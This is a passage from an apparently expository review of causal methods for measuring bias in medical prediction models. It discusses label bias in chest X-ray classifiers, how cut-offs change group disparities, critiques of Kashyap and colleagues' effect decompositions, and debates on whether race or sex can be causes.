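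The remedy also depends on the cause. If the cause is that disease is rarer among the young, hospitals could use a different cut-off for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that cut-offs are hard to estimate for small groups, and that hospitals would need to know every patient's group. If doctors missed disease in the training images, a new cut-off would not correct the labels, and Bernhardt and colleagues think someone would probably have to relabel the images.

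### How a fair model can look unfair

Bernhardt and colleagues' deeper objection is to the test data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any label bias in the training images was also in the test images.

Suppose the majority and minority groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are sick. The records are correct for the majority, but 50 of the sick minority patients have "no finding" on file. One model recognises every sick patient, while another reproduces the records exactly, including their mistakes.

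| Model and group | Underdiagnosis, measured | Overdiagnosis, measured | Underdiagnosis, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect model, minority | 0% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Copying model, majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying model, minority | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The perfect model seems unfair because it detects disease in 50 of the 850 minority patients recorded as "no finding", while the copying model seems completely fair even though it misses a quarter of the sick minority patients.

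Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction here. To show that the models underdiagnose, you have to assume that the test labels are right, but then the training labels are right too, and the models can't have learned the bias from them. This is a strong objection to the claim that the models amplify doctors' mistakes. It is a weaker objection to the finding that the models underdiagnose, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias as any difference in performance between groups, and wrong labels are not the only possible cause of such a difference.

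The table also rules out a fair model tested on biased labels as the explanation for the 2021 study's results. Such a model appears to overdiagnose the underserved group, but the study generally found less overdiagnosis in underserved groups. The two main remaining possibilities are that disease may really be rarer in those groups, or that the models may have learned from missed diagnoses to treat it as rarer. Either would lead a model to label more of those groups' ambiguous images as healthy, which would produce the pattern the study found.

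Chest X-rays are especially vulnerable to the second possibility. Jones and Glocker deliberately mislabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on correct labels. They repeated this for eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, including eye scans and skin photographs. When a model could not easily identify a patient's group from the image, the false labels did no significant harm, because the model learned from the other group what the disease looks like. The harm grew as the patient's group became easier to identify. In chest X-rays, models could identify race and sex more accurately than age.

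### Tests on resampled images

If age and the frequency of disease explain the gaps, balancing them across racial groups should make the gaps disappear. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using models like those in the 2021 study. They drew new test sets from the original images so that each racial group had equal weight and a similar mix of ages and diseases. The table gives underdiagnosis rates at the cut-off that makes the overall rate 20%.

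| Test images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap between Black and White patients disappeared in CheXpert and fell from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar dependence on age in a newer type of model, with underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC differing by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

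But resampling can't distinguish a group that has less disease from one whose disease is missed more often. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' images are labelled "no finding", compared with 29% of White patients'. If some of that difference comes from missed diagnoses, the researchers balanced the groups on a biased disease rate. Balancing age amounts to removing a spurious effect, as in the intensive care studies, but the difference in recorded disease may be part of the bias under investigation, and balancing removes that too. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that resampling does not correct wrong labels.

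They also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The gaps hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the cause lies in the test images and not in what the models learned. However, the same kind of program labelled both datasets, and both come from American hospitals. If the two datasets had the same labelling errors, swapping the models would not reveal them.

One disparity remained after resampling. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the CheXpert model found 72% of recorded cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients, and the MIMIC-CXR model found 80% and 85%. Both models also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, so much of the gap could come from where the cut-off falls. The CheXpert model was also slightly worse at ranking Black patients by how likely they were to have the condition. The cause remains unknown.

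Age and recorded disease account for most of the racial gap in "no finding", which weakens the case that the models discriminate by race. It is still unclear whether doctors or labelling programs missed more disease in some groups, because every test compared the models' predictions with the disputed labels.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Some of the critics later turned their objections into a general classification of dataset bias in *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023). Its causal graph starts with a patient's true condition, which affects both the image and the label. The image also contains signs of the patient's group. Dataset bias arises when group is connected to the condition, to how the condition looks, or to the label.

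| Disparity | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatologists changes how common skin disease appears to be in each racial group |
| Presentation | How the condition looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
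| Annotation | How people or programs label similar images | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | A program labels X-rays less accurately when the reports are in Spanish |

Jones and colleagues recommend identifying the type of disparity, then deciding whether it is fair, and only then choosing a remedy. As a rough test of fairness, they suggest asking whether the disparity would still exist in an unbiased version of the setting where the model will be used. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would still exist, so a model should use it, and forcing the model to ignore age would make its predictions worse.

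The remedy for an unfair disparity depends on its type. Researchers can address prevalence disparities by collecting more data or giving more weight to under-represented cases. They may have to relabel the images to correct annotation disparities. There may be no general solution for presentation disparities except better data.

The data alone can't establish which disparity is present. In the lung disease example, 6% of minority patients in dry homes and 18% of those in damp homes have a diagnosis, because doctors find only 60% of the minority's cases. But suppose doctors find 90% of cases in both groups, and the minority's true risks are 6.7% and 20% instead of 10% and 30%. The recorded rates are still 6% and 18%. The minority has 5 points more disease than the majority in the first scenario, where doctors miss 40% of the minority's cases, and 1.7 points less in the second, where doctors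 find the same share of cases in both groups.

Jones and colleagues call this the "no fair lunch" argument, after a theorem that no prediction method is best in every setting. For any dataset, it is possible to build opposing causal models that fit equally well, and a remedy that suits one may be wrong for the other. If an analyst adjusted the lung disease labels to fit the first account but the second were true, healthy people would be labelled as having the disease.

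The argument applies only to a single dataset considered alone, so it does not make every account equally believable. Other evidence, such as a survey that examines a random sample of each group, could show which account is right.

The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* classed 19% of the instances of bias in the literature it covered as label or annotation bias, and 38% as problems with who was represented in the data. These percentages reflect how often researchers reported each kind of bias, and label bias is harder to notice.

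### When equal performance misleads

Even with perfect labels, a good model may perform differently in different groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of calculating a model's accuracy separately for each group and treating any gap as a sign of unfairness.

Suppose a model outputs each patient's exact risk, which is either 10% or 60%, and flags everyone above 50%. Half of the majority and a fifth of the minority have a 60% risk.

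- Of 100 majority patients, 35 fall ill: 5 at low risk and 30 at high risk. The model flags 30 of the 35, or 86%.
- Of 100 minority patients, 20 fall ill: 8 at low risk and 12 at high risk. The model flags 12 of the 20, or 60%.

The model treats patients with equal risk the same way, and no model could estimate the risks better, yet it detects a much smaller share of the minority's cases. To equalize the shares, a hospital would have to use a different cut-off for one group or make the predictions worse. Equal shares would not prove the model fair either, because errors could happen to offset a difference in risk.

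Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population so that it resembles the group in question in some respect, then checking whether the model still performs differently for that group. In the example, majority patients reweighted to have the minority's mix of risks would also give 60%, so the gap would disappear. How to interpret any remaining gap depends on what the analyst matched.

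| Held equal | What a remaining gap suggests |
|---|---|
| Patients' recorded characteristics | Patients with the same characteristics have different risks in different groups |
| The outcome | Patients with the same outcome have different characteristics in different groups |
| The model's score | The same score means a different risk in different groups |

The right comparison depends on the causal graph. If the groups differ only in their characteristics, comparing people with the same characteristics removes the gap between groups, provided the model doesn't use group membership as an input. Under the same condition, if the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and the disease looks the same in everyone, comparing people with the same outcome removes the gap. If the disease also looks different between groups, neither comparison is enough.

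The method mostly gave the expected results in simulations with known causal graphs. Pfohl and colleagues also tried it on US census survey data. Recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than in predicting who had public health insurance, which suggests that the insurance data leave out something important that differs between racial groups.

A very poor model can pass some of these checks, because it may be equally bad for similar patients in every group. The checks also assume that the outcomes are recorded without bias, as Pfohl and colleagues stress. The copying model in the earlier example would pass all three if it could tell a patient's group from the image, but the perfect model would fail the third. Of the patients it marks as sick, all of those in the majority are recorded as having the disease but only 75% of those in the minority are, so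 the same score seems to mean a lower risk for the minority.

### Checking labels against something better

One inexpensive audit checks whether a model disagrees with the recorded labels on images from one group more often than on images from others. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this audit on a task where people outline part of an image. It warns that disagreement may come from a weak model or from images that are harder to read, rather than from wrong labels. The audit also underestimates the most severe bias, because a model trained on consistently wrong labels learns to reproduce them.

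A sounder approach is to have experts check a sample of the labels, where they would find many errors. Bernhardt and colleagues report that when CheXpert's creators compared their labelling program with radiologists, it scored as low as 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 is perfect. That figure covers all patients together, so it shows that the labels are noisy but not whether they are biased against a group.

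Checking every image is impractical, but unlabelled images can make estimates from a small checked sample more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses 500 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones to test whether a model detects an enlarged heart equally well in men and women. False alarms seemed about equally common in both sexes, but the share of cases detected may have differed. Using the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated difference in detection by 61%.

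Experts are not a perfect standard either. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. In about a fifth of cases, one accepted the label and the other rejected it. An auditor should therefore use several readers and, where possible, hide each patient's race and sex from them.

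A later CT scan or biopsy would settle more cases than another opinion. But if doctors order these tests less often for one group, an audit that relies on them will miss the same patients that the original records missed. To avoid that, researchers would have to choose patients at random from each group and give all of them the same test.

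## Do prediction models enlarge the bias in health records?

An analyst can test whether a prediction model adds to the bias in the records it was trained on by running the decomposition twice, once on the recorded outcome and once on the model's prediction. Both runs use the same patients, confounders and mediators. If the direct effect of race is 2 percentage points on diagnoses and 12 on predictions, the model seems to have added 10. This comparison can't detect diagnoses that doctors missed, because those errors are already in the first figure.

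### Four diseases

Kashyap and colleagues made this comparison for four diseases. Three of the tasks use the health records of about 5.3 million patients at a large urban medical centre. The fourth, predicting schizophrenia, uses billing data for 25 million people on Medicaid in 11 US states. Each task starts with patients already at risk, which makes prediction harder because most of them share the well-known risk factors.

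| Disease predicted | Patients included | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | People with ischaemic heart disease | Men minus women |
| Lupus | People with a symptom of lupus or a drug used to treat it | Men minus women |
| Type 2 diabetes | People at risk of diabetes | Black minus White |
| Schizophrenia | People with a diagnosis of psychosis | Black minus White |

Kashyap and colleagues chose each comparison because earlier research had found a disparity. Doctors miss heart attacks more often in women, for example, and diagnose schizophrenia too often in Black patients.

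The patient definitions for the first three tasks come from *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for foundation models of health records. A foundation model is a large model trained on a general task and then reused for specific ones. Here, the model learned to summarise a patient's whole history as 768 numbers by training to predict the next entry in the record. A simple regression then predicted each disease from those numbers, sex, race and how often the patient used healthcare. For schizophrenia, the researchers trained a separate model on counts of diagnoses, tests, procedures and prescriptions.

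The table gives the effects in percentage points. Adding the three effects gives the disparity.

| | Direct, records | Direct, model | Indirect, records | Indirect, model | Spurious, records | Spurious, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +0.3 | +7.3 | +0.8 | +15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Diabetes | +1.4 | +3.3 | +0.5 | +5.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
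| Schizophrenia | +1.8 | +12.0 | +1.7 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −6.9 |

The rate for men is 1 point higher than for women in the heart attack records, but 22 points higher in the model's predictions. Kashyap and colleagues report that the growth in the direct effect ranged from a factor of 2.4 for diabetes to 24 for heart attack. They conclude that models trained without attention to fairness introduce unfairness unpredictably.

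The factor of 24 means very little because the direct effect in the heart attack records has a 95% interval from −0.3 to +0.4. The true value could be zero, in which case no ratio exists, or it could favour women. The direct effects in the diabetes and schizophrenia records are above zero, but their intervals are wide. The schizophrenia interval runs from 0.5 to 3.1 points, so the model's 12.0 could be anywhere from 4 to 24 times as large.

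### Which way do the indirect effects point?

The signs of the indirect effects also need care. In their appendix, Kashyap and colleagues define the indirect effect so that subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total causal effect, but in their results tables they add the two. A positive indirect effect for heart attack means that records typical of men make a diagnosis more likely under one convention and less likely under the other.

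In their discussion, they use both readings of the sign. For heart attack, they take a positive sign to mean that records typical of men raise the chance of a diagnosis, which fits the tables. For the other three diseases, they follow the appendix, and so conclude that records typical of White patients make a diabetes diagnosis more likely.

Correlations reported elsewhere in the study can show whether subtraction is right for two of the diseases. If it were, the heart attack model would flag fewer men than women, since 7.3 − 15.3 is −8. But being male correlates positively with the model's predictions, and more strongly than with the recorded diagnoses. For diabetes, one of the corrected models has a direct effect of 2.0, an indirect effect of 4.1 and a spurious effect of 0.5. If subtraction were right, its predictions would be slightly higher for White patients, but they correlate negatively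 with being White and positively with being Black.

Addition fits both cases, and the table above uses it. Under this convention, the indirect effect for diabetes means that records typical of Black patients raise the predicted chance of diabetes, which is the opposite of the conclusion in the discussion. The same convention presumably holds for lupus and schizophrenia. If so, women's records look more like those of lupus patients, and Black patients' records look more like those of schizophrenia patients.

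### What a cut-off does to a gap

A prediction model usually produces a probability, but Kashyap and colleagues decomposed yes/no labels, which they made by flagging everyone above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that gave the best combination of sensitivity (the share of future cases flagged) and specificity (the share of other patients left unflagged). Comparing these labels with the recorded outcome is not fair, even though both are yes or no, because a cut-off alone can change the size of a gap.

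Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give an extreme example. A company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and nothing else is known about them. A model correctly predicts a 49% chance of being hired for each woman and 51% for each man. If the company then hires everyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, it hires every man and no women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

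The earlier intensive care example shows what happens to the separate effects. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk of death exactly, and the hospital flags patients whose risk is above a cut-off for closer monitoring. The table compares two cut-offs. Each figure is again the majority's rate minus the minority's.

| | Deaths | Flagged at 20% risk | Flagged at 10.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
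| Direct effect | +1.0 | 0 | +12 |
| Indirect effect | −4.0 | −20 | −14 |
| Spurious effect | +3.6 | +6 | +24 |
| Disparity | +0.6 | −14 | +22 |

With a cut-off of 20%, the hospital flags exactly the severely ill in both groups. The direct effect disappears, and the difference in severity creates a much larger disparity than it did in the death rates. With a cut-off of 10.5%, the one extra point of risk in the majority affects who gets a flag. Among old patients who are not severely ill, those in the majority have a risk of 11% and are flagged, while those in the minority have a risk of 10% and are not. Changing the cut-off moves the disparity from 14 points in one direction to 22 in the other, although the model and its predictions stay the same.

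Plečko and Bareinboim prove that when the predicted probabilities are as accurate as the data allow, only the cut-off can add bias. The formulas for the direct, indirect and spurious effects use the outcome only through P(y | x, z, w), the chance of the outcome given a patient's group, confounders and mediators. The best possible model predicts exactly this chance, so its probabilities have the same three effects as the outcome. Any extra effect in the labels comes from rounding the probabilities up or down at the cut-off. The paper calls the change due to rounding the margin complement and splits it along the same three paths.

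They tried this on intensive care records from Boston, with a model that flags the half of patients most likely to die in hospital or stay longer than ten days. For a given medical profile, White patients were more likely to be flagged than African-American patients. The cut-off pushed all three effects further in the direction they already had. (The sorting differs from the later study of the same hospital, which treats chronic illness as a mediator. Here it is a confounder.)

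Researchers had noticed the problem earlier in image recognition. In one experiment in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), changing the cut-offs without changing the model reduced a standard measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

### How many patients did the models flag?

If a model flags 20 times as many people as ever receive the diagnosis, a gap 20 times as large would not be surprising. Kashyap and colleagues report neither number, but both can be roughly estimated.

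The results include an undefined "calibration" column that behaves like the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. When a disease is rare, a model that gives everyone the same low probability has a Brier score close to the share of patients who get the disease. One of the corrected models was little or no better than guessing, and its scores were 0.011 for heart attack, 0.001 for lupus, 0.017 for diabetes and 0.071 for schizophrenia. If the column does report Brier scores, about 1% of patients went on to be diagnosed with heart attack, 0.1% with lupus, 2% with diabetes and 8% with schizophrenia.

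Each model's accuracy roughly determines the share of patients it flags. The heart attack model has an accuracy of 0.81, meaning it has an 81% chance of ranking a random future case above a random other patient. If the scores of future cases and other patients form two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off catches 73% of future cases and also flags 27% of other patients.

| | Diagnosed | Flagged | Growth in patients | Growth in total causal effect | Growth in direct effect |
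|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.1% | 27% | 25 times | 21 times | 24 times |
| Lupus | 0.1% | 41% | about 400 times | 25 times | 19 times |
| Diabetes | 1.7% | 34% | 20 times | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| Schizophrenia | 7.7% | 34% | 4.4 times | 3.8 times | 6.7 times |

These estimates are crude, especially for lupus, where rounding alone could change the ratio by a factor of two. Still, in all four tasks the total causal effect grew less than the number of patients did, so the models may have narrowed the gaps relative to the number of people flagged. For diabetes, the total causal effect in the records is about as large as the overall diagnosis rate, while in the model it is about a quarter of the share of people flagged.

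Schizophrenia is the worrying exception because its direct effect seems to have grown faster than the number of patients, although the uncertainty in the recorded effect means this is not certain.

If staff act on the flags, 22 more men than women in every 100 will get extra attention for their hearts, whatever causes the gap. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the cut-off is responsible, the hospital can raise it and flag fewer people, without retraining the model. If the model has learned to rely on sex more than the facts justify, changing the cut-off won't correct that.

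Plečko and Bareinboim think regulators should decide in advance whether cut-offs may enlarge differences between groups. What they call weak business necessity allows predicted probabilities to reflect a justified difference, but doesn't allow the cut-off to add to it. Strong business necessity allows both. A hospital that defends the use of severity in predicting deaths would still have to say whether it defends the widening from −4 to −20 in the table of cut-offs.

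Kashyap and colleagues could measure how much bias the models added by decomposing the predicted probabilities instead of the labels, but they would have to recalibrate the probabilities first. If the undefined column is the Brier score, the original heart attack model scored 0.387, which means it gave typical healthy patients around a 60% probability of a heart attack.

### A direct effect in models that can't see sex

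As one correction, Kashyap and colleagues retrained each model without race or sex. This appeared to increase the bias for lupus, where the direct effect of sex went from −3.8 points to −8.9 (interval −9.4 to −7.7).

That result can't be right. The direct effect compares predictions for men and women who have the same confounders and mediators. A model whose only inputs are the confounders and mediators must give such a man and woman the same prediction, so its direct effect is exactly zero.

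The likely explanation is that the researchers kept only the mediators most useful for predicting the disease when they estimated the effects. Any influence of sex that passes through a discarded mediator then counts as direct. The total causal effect is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the mediators, and it grew in size from −5.0 to −7.9 points. Without race and sex as inputs, the lupus model became more likely to flag women, but it did so through their medical records.

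The same check casts doubt on the original models.

| | Direct effect, original model | Direct effect, without race and sex | What the second figure should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +7.3 | +5.8 | 0 |
| Lupus | −3.8 | −8.9 | 0 |
| Diabetes | +3.3 | +4.7 | 0 |
| Schizophrenia | +12.0 | +1.4 | 0 |

For the first three diseases, the error is about as large as the effect under study, or larger. Most of the "direct bias against women" in the heart attack model could be an indirect effect misclassified as direct. The error can differ between models, so the original direct effects aren't necessarily zero, but there is little reason to believe the figures.

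The schizophrenia task passes the test because the interval for its second figure, −0.4 to +3.0, includes zero, as it should. It is also the only task in which the researchers used a different technique to choose mediators. Of the four claims of amplification, only this one has real support. The model's predictions appear to depend on a patient's race considerably more than the recorded diagnoses do.

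Leaving out a protected attribute can make other measures of fairness worse for legitimate reasons, because the remaining variables partly stand in for it. Mahajan reports an example from law school data in *CausalFairnessInAction*. Changing a Black student's race to White, along with everything race affects, raised the predicted grade by 0.50 in a model trained without race and by almost nothing in a model that included it. The near-zero figure is doubtful, because the same analysis finds that the model with race predicts grades 0.98 higher for White students and attributes none of that difference to confounders. Changing race should therefore have changed that model's predictions too.

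### What the corrections achieved

Kashyap and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the effects:

- **Resampling** estimates how the protected attribute and the mediators would be distributed if a chosen effect were as small as possible, then averages the predictions over that distribution.
- **Penalties** make the model pay during training for a large direct, indirect or spurious effect, or for all three.
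- **Feature selection** drops some of the mediators. An "unbiased" version drops those that differ most between the groups, and a "greedy" version also considers how useful each one is for prediction.
- **Dropping race and sex** leaves everything else in place.

Each cell below gives the model's accuracy, then the direct effect in percentage points.

| | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
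|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.81, +7.3 | 0.63, −3.8 | 0.72, +3.3 | 0.76, +12.0 |
| Resampling | 0.81, +0.7 | 0.70, −2.2 | 0.74, +2.0 | 0.73, +0.8 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.66, −3.2 | 0.65, −0.2 | 0.69, −1.1 | 0.74, −0.3 |
| Penalty on direct effect | 0.67, −2.8 | 0.51, −0.2 | 0.68, +0.1 | 0.75, −0.2 |
| Greedy selection | 0.76, −0.5 | 0.58, −0.7 | 0.68, −1.0 | 0.76, −0.4 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.70, −0.6 | 0.68, −0.9 | 0.64, 0.0 | 0.70, +0.7 |
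| Dropping race and sex | 0.81, +5.8 | 0.73, −8.9 | 0.72, +4.7 | 0.76, +1.4 |

No method worked best in every case. For heart attack predictions, resampling was the best choice for the direct effect, which it removed with almost no loss of accuracy, but it left an indirect effect of 10.7 points. Greedy selection reduced the indirect effect to 7.4 points and "unbiased" selection reduced it to 2.7, each with a further loss of accuracy. For diabetes, penalizing all effects and penalizing only the direct effect both made the direct and indirect effects indistinguishable from zero, with accuracies of 0.69 and 0.68 respectively.

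Two methods from outside the causal literature did badly. One learns a summary of each patient that hides their group, and the other penalises unequal error rates. Most of the resulting models had accuracy close to chance, and random predictions have no effects to measure. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that such methods can't handle the disparities in health data. They don't discuss an exception, lupus, where the model trained with the penalty on unequal error rates had all three effects near zero and an accuracy of 0.62, hardly below the original model's.

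For schizophrenia, the researchers highlight greedy selection, which removes the direct effect and keeps accuracy at 0.758. But dropping race does almost the same, with an accuracy of 0.756. Neither method reduces the spurious effect, which lowers the share of Black patients flagged by more than 6 percentage points. Once the direct effect is gone, the spurious effect outweighs the remaining effects, so the model flags White patients slightly more often than Black patients. "Unbiased" selection shrinks the spurious effect to −4.2 points but lowers accuracy to 0.70.

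Penalising one effect can also increase another. In the schizophrenia model, penalising only the indirect effect raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 17.7 points, and penalising only the spurious effect raised it to 19.4.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, propose a definition of a fair model that would rule out such side effects. The model must set the unacceptable effects to zero and keep each acceptable effect the same size as in the recorded outcome. A schizophrenia model trained this way to remove the indirect effect could not have become more reliant on race as a result.

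They measure how much prediction error increases when the model has to remove an effect to make its predictions fairer. As with the mediators, the order of removal can matter, because removing the direct effect may add less error once the indirect effect is gone, so they average over every possible order. They then divide the reduction in disparity by the increase in error to find which effect's removal reduces disparity most per unit of added error.

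In the analysis of US government salaries, removing the direct effect of sex gave the best trade-off between reducing bias and keeping accuracy. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, because it discarded much of the information that education and type of work provide about pay. The heart attack results follow a similar pattern, but the researchers may not have separated the direct and indirect effects correctly.

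Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is true in the sense that a model that must satisfy an extra condition can't do better than the best model without it. Yet several corrected models for lupus and one for diabetes were more accurate than the originals. The most accurate lupus model left out race and sex, which the original included.

The two findings are compatible, because the original lupus model was far from the best possible. It had so few cases to learn from that it probably fitted chance patterns in the training data, and restricting it helped. The apparent gain is also uncertain, because the intervals overlap (0.57 to 0.68 for the original model and 0.66 to 0.79 for the one without race and sex). Accuracy here means agreement with recorded diagnoses. If doctors diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black patients, a model that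 avoids this error will score as less accurate even though it is right more often.

The size of the loss in accuracy can matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a sufficient loss as a justification for business necessity, and that the American version of the defence depends on whether a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose equally well. A developer could hardly use that argument to keep race in the schizophrenia model, where leaving it out lowers accuracy by 0.003 and removes most of the direct effect.

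## Is a direct effect of race or sex discrimination?

If a prediction model shows a direct effect of race, and the analyst has included all its other inputs, then the model uses race. Data on deaths or diagnoses are harder to interpret. There, the direct effect is whatever the recorded confounders and mediators leave unexplained, and it can contain several things at once. Suppose men with heart failure die more often than women of the same age with the same test results:

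- **Unequal treatment.** Doctors may prescribe the right drugs to fewer men.
- **Biology.** The disease may progress differently in men's and women's bodies.
- **Missing variables.** More of the men may have a lung disease that isn't in the data.
- **Selection.** Men may put off seeing a doctor, so that only the sicker ones enter the dataset.

Only unequal treatment is clearly discrimination. The size of the direct effect also depends on which mediators the analyst measures. Adding lung disease as a mediator would shrink the direct effect without any change in how doctors behaved.

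Nagesh and colleagues, who made a synthetic copy of heart failure records, found a direct effect of sex on death in the real records and took it to suggest "disparate treatment against male patients". Disparate treatment requires someone to make a decision, but the effect they found was on death, and their data don't include drugs, operations or anything else that a doctor did. Unequal treatment may be part of the effect, but these records can't show whether it is.

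### Can race or sex be a cause at all?

Some statisticians object that race and sex can't have effects of any kind. In 1986 Paul Holland argued that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, a view known by the slogan "no causation without manipulation". A researcher can assign patients a drug but not a race. Holland's *Causation and Race* (2003) still gives race a role in causal studies, because researchers need to know whether a treatment works differently in Black and White people.

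Judea Pearl and others reply that practical or ethical obstacles to changing something don't stop it from being a cause. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks the problem is often that there are too many possible manipulations. We could imagine changing a person's appearance, how others see them, or whether their society has racial disparities, and each change would have different effects. If a company rejected a Black applicant last week, we don't usually want to know what would have happened had she lived her whole life as a White woman, in which case she might never have applied.

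### Perceived race at the moment of decision

One popular reply to Holland is to manipulate what a decision-maker believes about a person's race. Gaebler and colleagues imagine replacing "white" with "Black" in a police report before a prosecutor reads it. They say the resulting change in charging rates closely matches the legal idea of disparate treatment. They found that perceived race and gender had little effect on whether prosecutors brought charges in about 20,000 felony arrests in one US county.

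Weinberger agrees that perceived race captures something important, but points out that it can't replace race throughout a causal graph. A current employer's perception of an applicant's race, for example, can't have caused earlier discrimination that denied her a good education. For the same reason, hospital staff's perception of patients' race is useful for studying what the staff do, but can't explain why one group arrives sicker.

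Weinberger instead treats such experiments as manipulating a signal of race. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers similar CVs with stereotypically Black or White names, and the names affected how many applicants got a callback. The experiment works because employers take a name as a sign of race. The researchers didn't change any applicant's race, and they weren't interested in names for their own sake. But the name must signal race and little else, which is hard to guarantee because other studies have found that stereotypically Black names also trigger beliefs about income and criminal records.

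### Do equal records make people alike?

The most radical critics reject the causal approach entirely. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling an act "discrimination" both describes and condemns it, so measuring an effect of race isn't enough to establish discrimination. In her view, one also needs an account of what racial categories are, and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given what those categories are.

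*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) challenges modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph is a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley example, an analyst measures the direct effect of sex by imagining that an applicant's sex changes while their department choice stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On this view, if a society steers women towards certain fields, that steering is part of what it means to be a woman there. An analyst who holds all such things fixed leaves only a physical trait to vary. But they argue that sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong because of what that trait means to people.

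In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) apply a similar argument to the prosecutors that Gaebler and colleagues studied. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may be more surprised when a Black arrestee has no earlier arrests than when a White one has none. If police arrest a Black person and a White person in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor might expect to find the Black person there but not the White one. Matching two arrestees on the facts in their files can therefore make them differ in how surprising those facts are to the prosecutor.

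They therefore argue that analysts who match people on their records are making a moral claim that people with equal records deserve equal treatment. The claim may be right, but it doesn't come from the data. If prosecutors charged White arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of earlier arrests, we would still have to decide whether this was discrimination or a fair allowance for biased policing.

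The argument also applies to medical decisions. A doctor may blame one patient's three missed appointments on carelessness and another's three on a lack of transport. An analyst who matches patients on missed appointments would treat the two patients as alike.

This criticism has less force when the outcome is death. A dangerous potassium level can stop a heart regardless of what anyone thinks it means, so an analyst can reasonably ask how many deaths result from one group's worse test results. But the critics also argue that calling an effect discrimination requires a moral premise, and this applies to deaths at least as much as to charges.

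### Letting other traits vary with race

Defenders of causal models have a good answer to the claim that a socially constructed category can't have measurable effects. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that researchers can choose whether to hold everything else equal when they define an effect of race, although many people on both sides assume they must. People usually assign others to a racial category by actual or presumed descent, so a researcher can change the category and let other traits change with it.

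Leavitt defines an effect of race on a decision-maker as

y(1, v) − y(0, v′),

where y is the decision, 1 and 0 are the two racial categories, and v and v′ are the other traits in the two files. If v and v′ have the same distribution, the average difference is the all-else-equal effect. If v follows the distribution of traits in one racial group and v′ the distribution in the other, it is the within-race effect. Researchers can also hold some traits equal and let others vary. One randomised experiment can supply all these estimates, because only the weights on the responses differ.

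The earlier blood pressure example shows how much the results can differ. In that example, doctors intensified treatment more often for insured patients, whatever their race. Because more White patients had insurance, the overall rates were 70% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. If researchers gave these doctors invented files with race and insurance assigned at random, the all-else-equal effect would be zero. The within-race effect, which uses each race's own mix of insurance, would be 10 percentage points.

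Leavitt found a similar difference between the two effects in real data from an experiment on Spanish-language election campaigning. Hispanic voters showed no clear preference for a Hispanic candidate as measured by the all-else-equal effect, but did show one as measured by the within-race effect.

This answers the objection that causal inference can only study race as a bare physical trait. It doesn't establish which effect counts as discrimination, a question Leavitt leaves partly to moral theories. In the example, someone still has to decide whether doctors may base treatment on insurance, the same choice Jackson described when he asked which variables are "allowable".

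### Being White and living without racism

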